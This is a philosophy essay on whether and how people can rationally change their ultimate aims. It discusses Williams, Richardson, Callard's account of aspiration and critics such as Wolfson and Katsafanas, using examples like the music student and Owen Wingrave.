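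Williams says that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion, and he thinks a good theory should preserve this vagueness. Suppose Owen spends a week with a regiment and begins to picture army life differently. It isn't obvious whether he has deliberated or been converted. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* points out that a critic could attack Williams here by showing that the notion of a sound route undermines his own doctrine, without deciding whether people have reasons unconnected to their motives. An observer who claims there was a route should be able to describe its steps and show that each began from something Owen cared about at the time.

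### When does specifying an aim become replacing it?

Richardson (1994) argues that we can determine our ends rationally, including our final ends. Many ends are too vague to act on until we make them more specific. A man who wants to do something big for his wife's birthday has to decide whether that will be a trip for two, a party, an extravagant present or a day to herself. If he chooses the party, it will be the big thing he does for her rather than a means to it.

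In *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson draws on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom to argue that choosing one of the four need not be arbitrary, even if the vague end allows them all. We should specify an end in whatever way best fits all our other ends, and experience trains us to notice which of them a situation affects. If the wife hates crowds and the husband wants her to enjoy herself, a party fits badly. The specific aim is new, because "something big" didn't entail it, but it isn't arbitrary.

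A natural way to tell whether someone has specified an end or replaced it is to ask whether achieving the new end would always achieve the old one too. A two-person trip to Rome passes this test if it would be something big for her birthday. Suppose a nurse wants to help the sick and specifies that end as running a clinic for them. Over the years the clinic turns into a business that helps hardly anyone, but she works as hard as ever to keep it open. Keeping it open no longer achieves the old end, so if she knows this and carries on, she has probably replaced it.

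The student who dropped law for music is a harder case, because music isn't a way of specifying law. But if the student wanted to do something worthwhile, law could have been one specification of that aim and music another. The student would then have replaced the specific aim and kept the vague one. The vague aim may not have influenced the student's choices, though. If it did, evidence that law wasn't worthwhile should have weakened the student's commitment to law. A student who loved legal argument for its own sake might have carried on despite that evidence.

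The test excludes less when the end is vague. Almost any pursuit could count as a way of living well, so one could say "she always wanted to live well" after nearly any change. Richardson's requirement of fit helps, because a new pursuit also has to suit the person's other ends, but two pursuits may suit them equally well. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man has to choose between looking after his mother and fighting for his country. Callard supposes that he cares equally about both and chooses his mother. Because he already loved her, his choice is neither a mere whim nor the creation of a new value.

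### The student who pinches herself awake

Callard thinks specification also leaves out people who don't yet understand what they are after. Someone who wants an entertaining evening, but hasn't decided what kind, already knows that she should finish her work in the afternoon. She can act on the part of her aim that she knows and fill in the rest later. Callard argues that an *aspirant*, her term for someone trying to acquire a value she only partly grasps, can't divide up her aim like this. The aspirant learns what she is aiming at by pursuing it.

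Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names her Jane and contrasts her with a classmate, Brad. Brad wants a good grade and doesn't mind whether he comes to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would reject any way of getting it that didn't also help her appreciate music for its own sake. She doesn't yet appreciate it that way. She promises herself chocolate for listening a little longer, and pinches herself to stay awake at concerts. When someone asks what she hopes to get out of the class, she can't give an answer that satisfies her.

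According to Callard, Jane acts on a *proleptic reason*, a kind of reason Callard introduced in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016). It involves both things that appeal to Jane now, such as the grade and the chocolate, and the value of music as she will appreciate it if she succeeds. Callard insists that these are two aspects of a single reason. If Jane cited only the value of music, she would be claiming to love it more than she does, and if she cited only the grade, she would sound like Brad.

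This is meant to escape the dilemma. Callard takes Strawson to be making two demands. The old self and the new self must be connected, so that what justifies the values of one depends on the other. And the new self must have some value that doesn't depend on the old self's values. These demands conflict only if the old self has to justify the new one, and Callard has the new self justify the old one instead. Jane judges her present efforts by the standards of the listener she hopes to become, and that listener's understanding of music makes her present reason a good one. Causation still runs forward in time, with Jane's early grasp of music leading to her later grasp.

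Callard says such a person can look back years later and say, "This was what I was after all along." Such hindsight is poor evidence of a wider objective, because Jane might have said the same about concert halls if the concerts had left her with a passion for architecture instead. We would learn more by offering both students a guaranteed top grade in the first week, whether or not they came back. Brad would leave, but if Jane stayed, she was already after something besides the grade. We still wouldn't know how much of her later love of music was already there.

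### Are ordinary reasons enough?

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, argues that Callard creates the puzzle herself by placing "bizarre side conditions" (abstract) on what may count as Jane's reason. Callard says aspirants partly grasp a value, but Wolfson thinks she treats them as not grasping it at all when she explains what they do. She seems to accept an answer to "why are you taking this class?" only if it refers to the full value of music, which the student can't yet know.

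Without that restriction, Wolfson easily finds reasons. The student may find music interesting, be curious about a piece that moved her, or have noticed that other people get more out of listening than she does. These are a learner's reasons, and she can fully understand them. Wolfson adds that, by Callard's standards, someone ordering liver and onions for the first time wouldn't know what she wanted either.

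Wolfson also considers a student who takes no pleasure in music and has to bribe herself with chocolate. He suspects she feels guilty about not appreciating something she believes to be good, which is also an ordinary motive, though a less flattering one.

Part of the dispute concerns two women in Callard's book, Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is satisfied with this, but Anne aspires to appreciate music more, so Callard thinks that only Anne has a reason to take a class. Wolfson replies that we can describe Anne as dissatisfied, and that her dissatisfaction is already part of her motivational set. Williams could therefore explain her reason without appealing to her future self. In a passage Wolfson quotes, Callard denies that deliberation, however loosely we understand it, could take a beginner all the way to the intrinsic value of what she is pursuing. Wolfson answers that it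 doesn't have to get her there at once, because her desire and her understanding can grow together.

Katsafanas describes how he came to love running for its own sake. He used to hate it, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. He deliberately tried to enjoy the running itself. It became easier, and he discovered new things to like about it, such as the feeling of control over his own fatigue. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, but those reasons changed.

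Katsafanas doubts that Callard's other observations call for a new kind of reason, because they also apply to ordinary cases. Jane's two motives don't simply add up, but the same is true of an athlete who wants to win and also wants opponents who might beat him. Jane can't fully explain what she is doing, but most people who get into an argument with a friend can't either. Katsafanas also doubts that one reason could explain months or years of activity, since even someone eating a salad may have several reasons, such as wanting something crunchy, filling and healthy.

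That last remark should also worry anyone who wants to trace every new aim to an old one. If an observer may divide desires as he likes, he can probably find an earlier desire to match any later aim. Katsafanas's account of his running is more convincing than a match found that way, because he could name the things he liked about it before he liked running itself.

Even if ordinary reasons explain all these cases, someone's ultimate aim may still have changed, though a Humean might conclude otherwise. Suppose Katsafanas had to run on a treadmill in a noisy basement, with no fresh air, peace of mind or challenge. If he still wanted to run, his love of running would no longer depend on the benefits that got him started. He would have acquired a new fundamental preference and had good reasons for the steps that led to it. This possibility is easy to miss in the dilemma because "follows from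 old values" can describe either how someone acquired a value or what the value depends on now.

In his review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, Robert Hartman agrees with her that the dilemma offers a false choice, since a person can begin with a partial grasp of a value and improve that grasp by her own efforts. But he objects to her account of responsibility. Callard holds that people deserve praise for features of themselves to the extent that they aspired to them. She also says that aspiration begins before the aspirant has any control over it, so people would get some credit for a stage in which they did nothing. And someone who works hard to live up to values she already has would get no credit, because that isn't aspiration.

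### What justified the change and what produced it

It is easy to confuse whether an earlier aim justified a change like the student's with whether an earlier aim was operative, meaning that it governed what the student did. Williams gives an example in which the answers differ. A man who wants a gin and tonic mixes one without knowing that the bottle he is using contains petrol. His wish for gin explains why he drinks it, but gives him no reason to drink petrol.

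The answers can also differ in the opposite way. Suppose Owen Wingrave does join the army. In three of the following four versions of the story, he has always wanted to see India.

| Why Owen joins | Did an earlier aim justify joining? | Was an earlier aim operative? |
|---|---|---|
| He wants to see India and knows that the army will send him there | Yes | Yes |
| He wants to see India and wrongly believes that the army will send him there | No | Yes |
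| The army would send him to India, but he never thinks of this, and his family's speech sweeps him along | Yes | No |
| He has no wish to see India, hates everything about the army, and his family's speech sweeps him along | No | No |

In the third version, an observer could prove that Owen had an excellent reason to join and still be wrong about his aim. Someone could test what his aim was by telling him that his regiment will never leave England. He should lose interest in the first two versions, but the news should make no difference in the third.

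Callard similarly separates what justifies Jane's efforts from what causes them. She allows that Jane's earlier desires might cause every step Jane takes, and denies only that they supply the standard for judging those steps. So an earlier aim may have moved Jane to act even if Callard is right about justification. We would also need evidence that Jane took the class out of curiosity before accepting that explanation, even if Wolfson is right that curiosity would justify taking it.

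If the student dropped law *for* a reason, that reason must have both favoured the change and helped to produce it. Suppose it was the wish for an audience. That wish was at work when the student changed course, but a wider objective must also be at work before and after. The student may have first felt the wish at a concert a month before the change, long after choosing law, and may now be happy to play alone. To show that the student wanted an audience all along, we would need evidence from the law years, such as a preference for arguing mock trials over working in the library. We would also need to know whether the student would keep playing if nobody came to listen.
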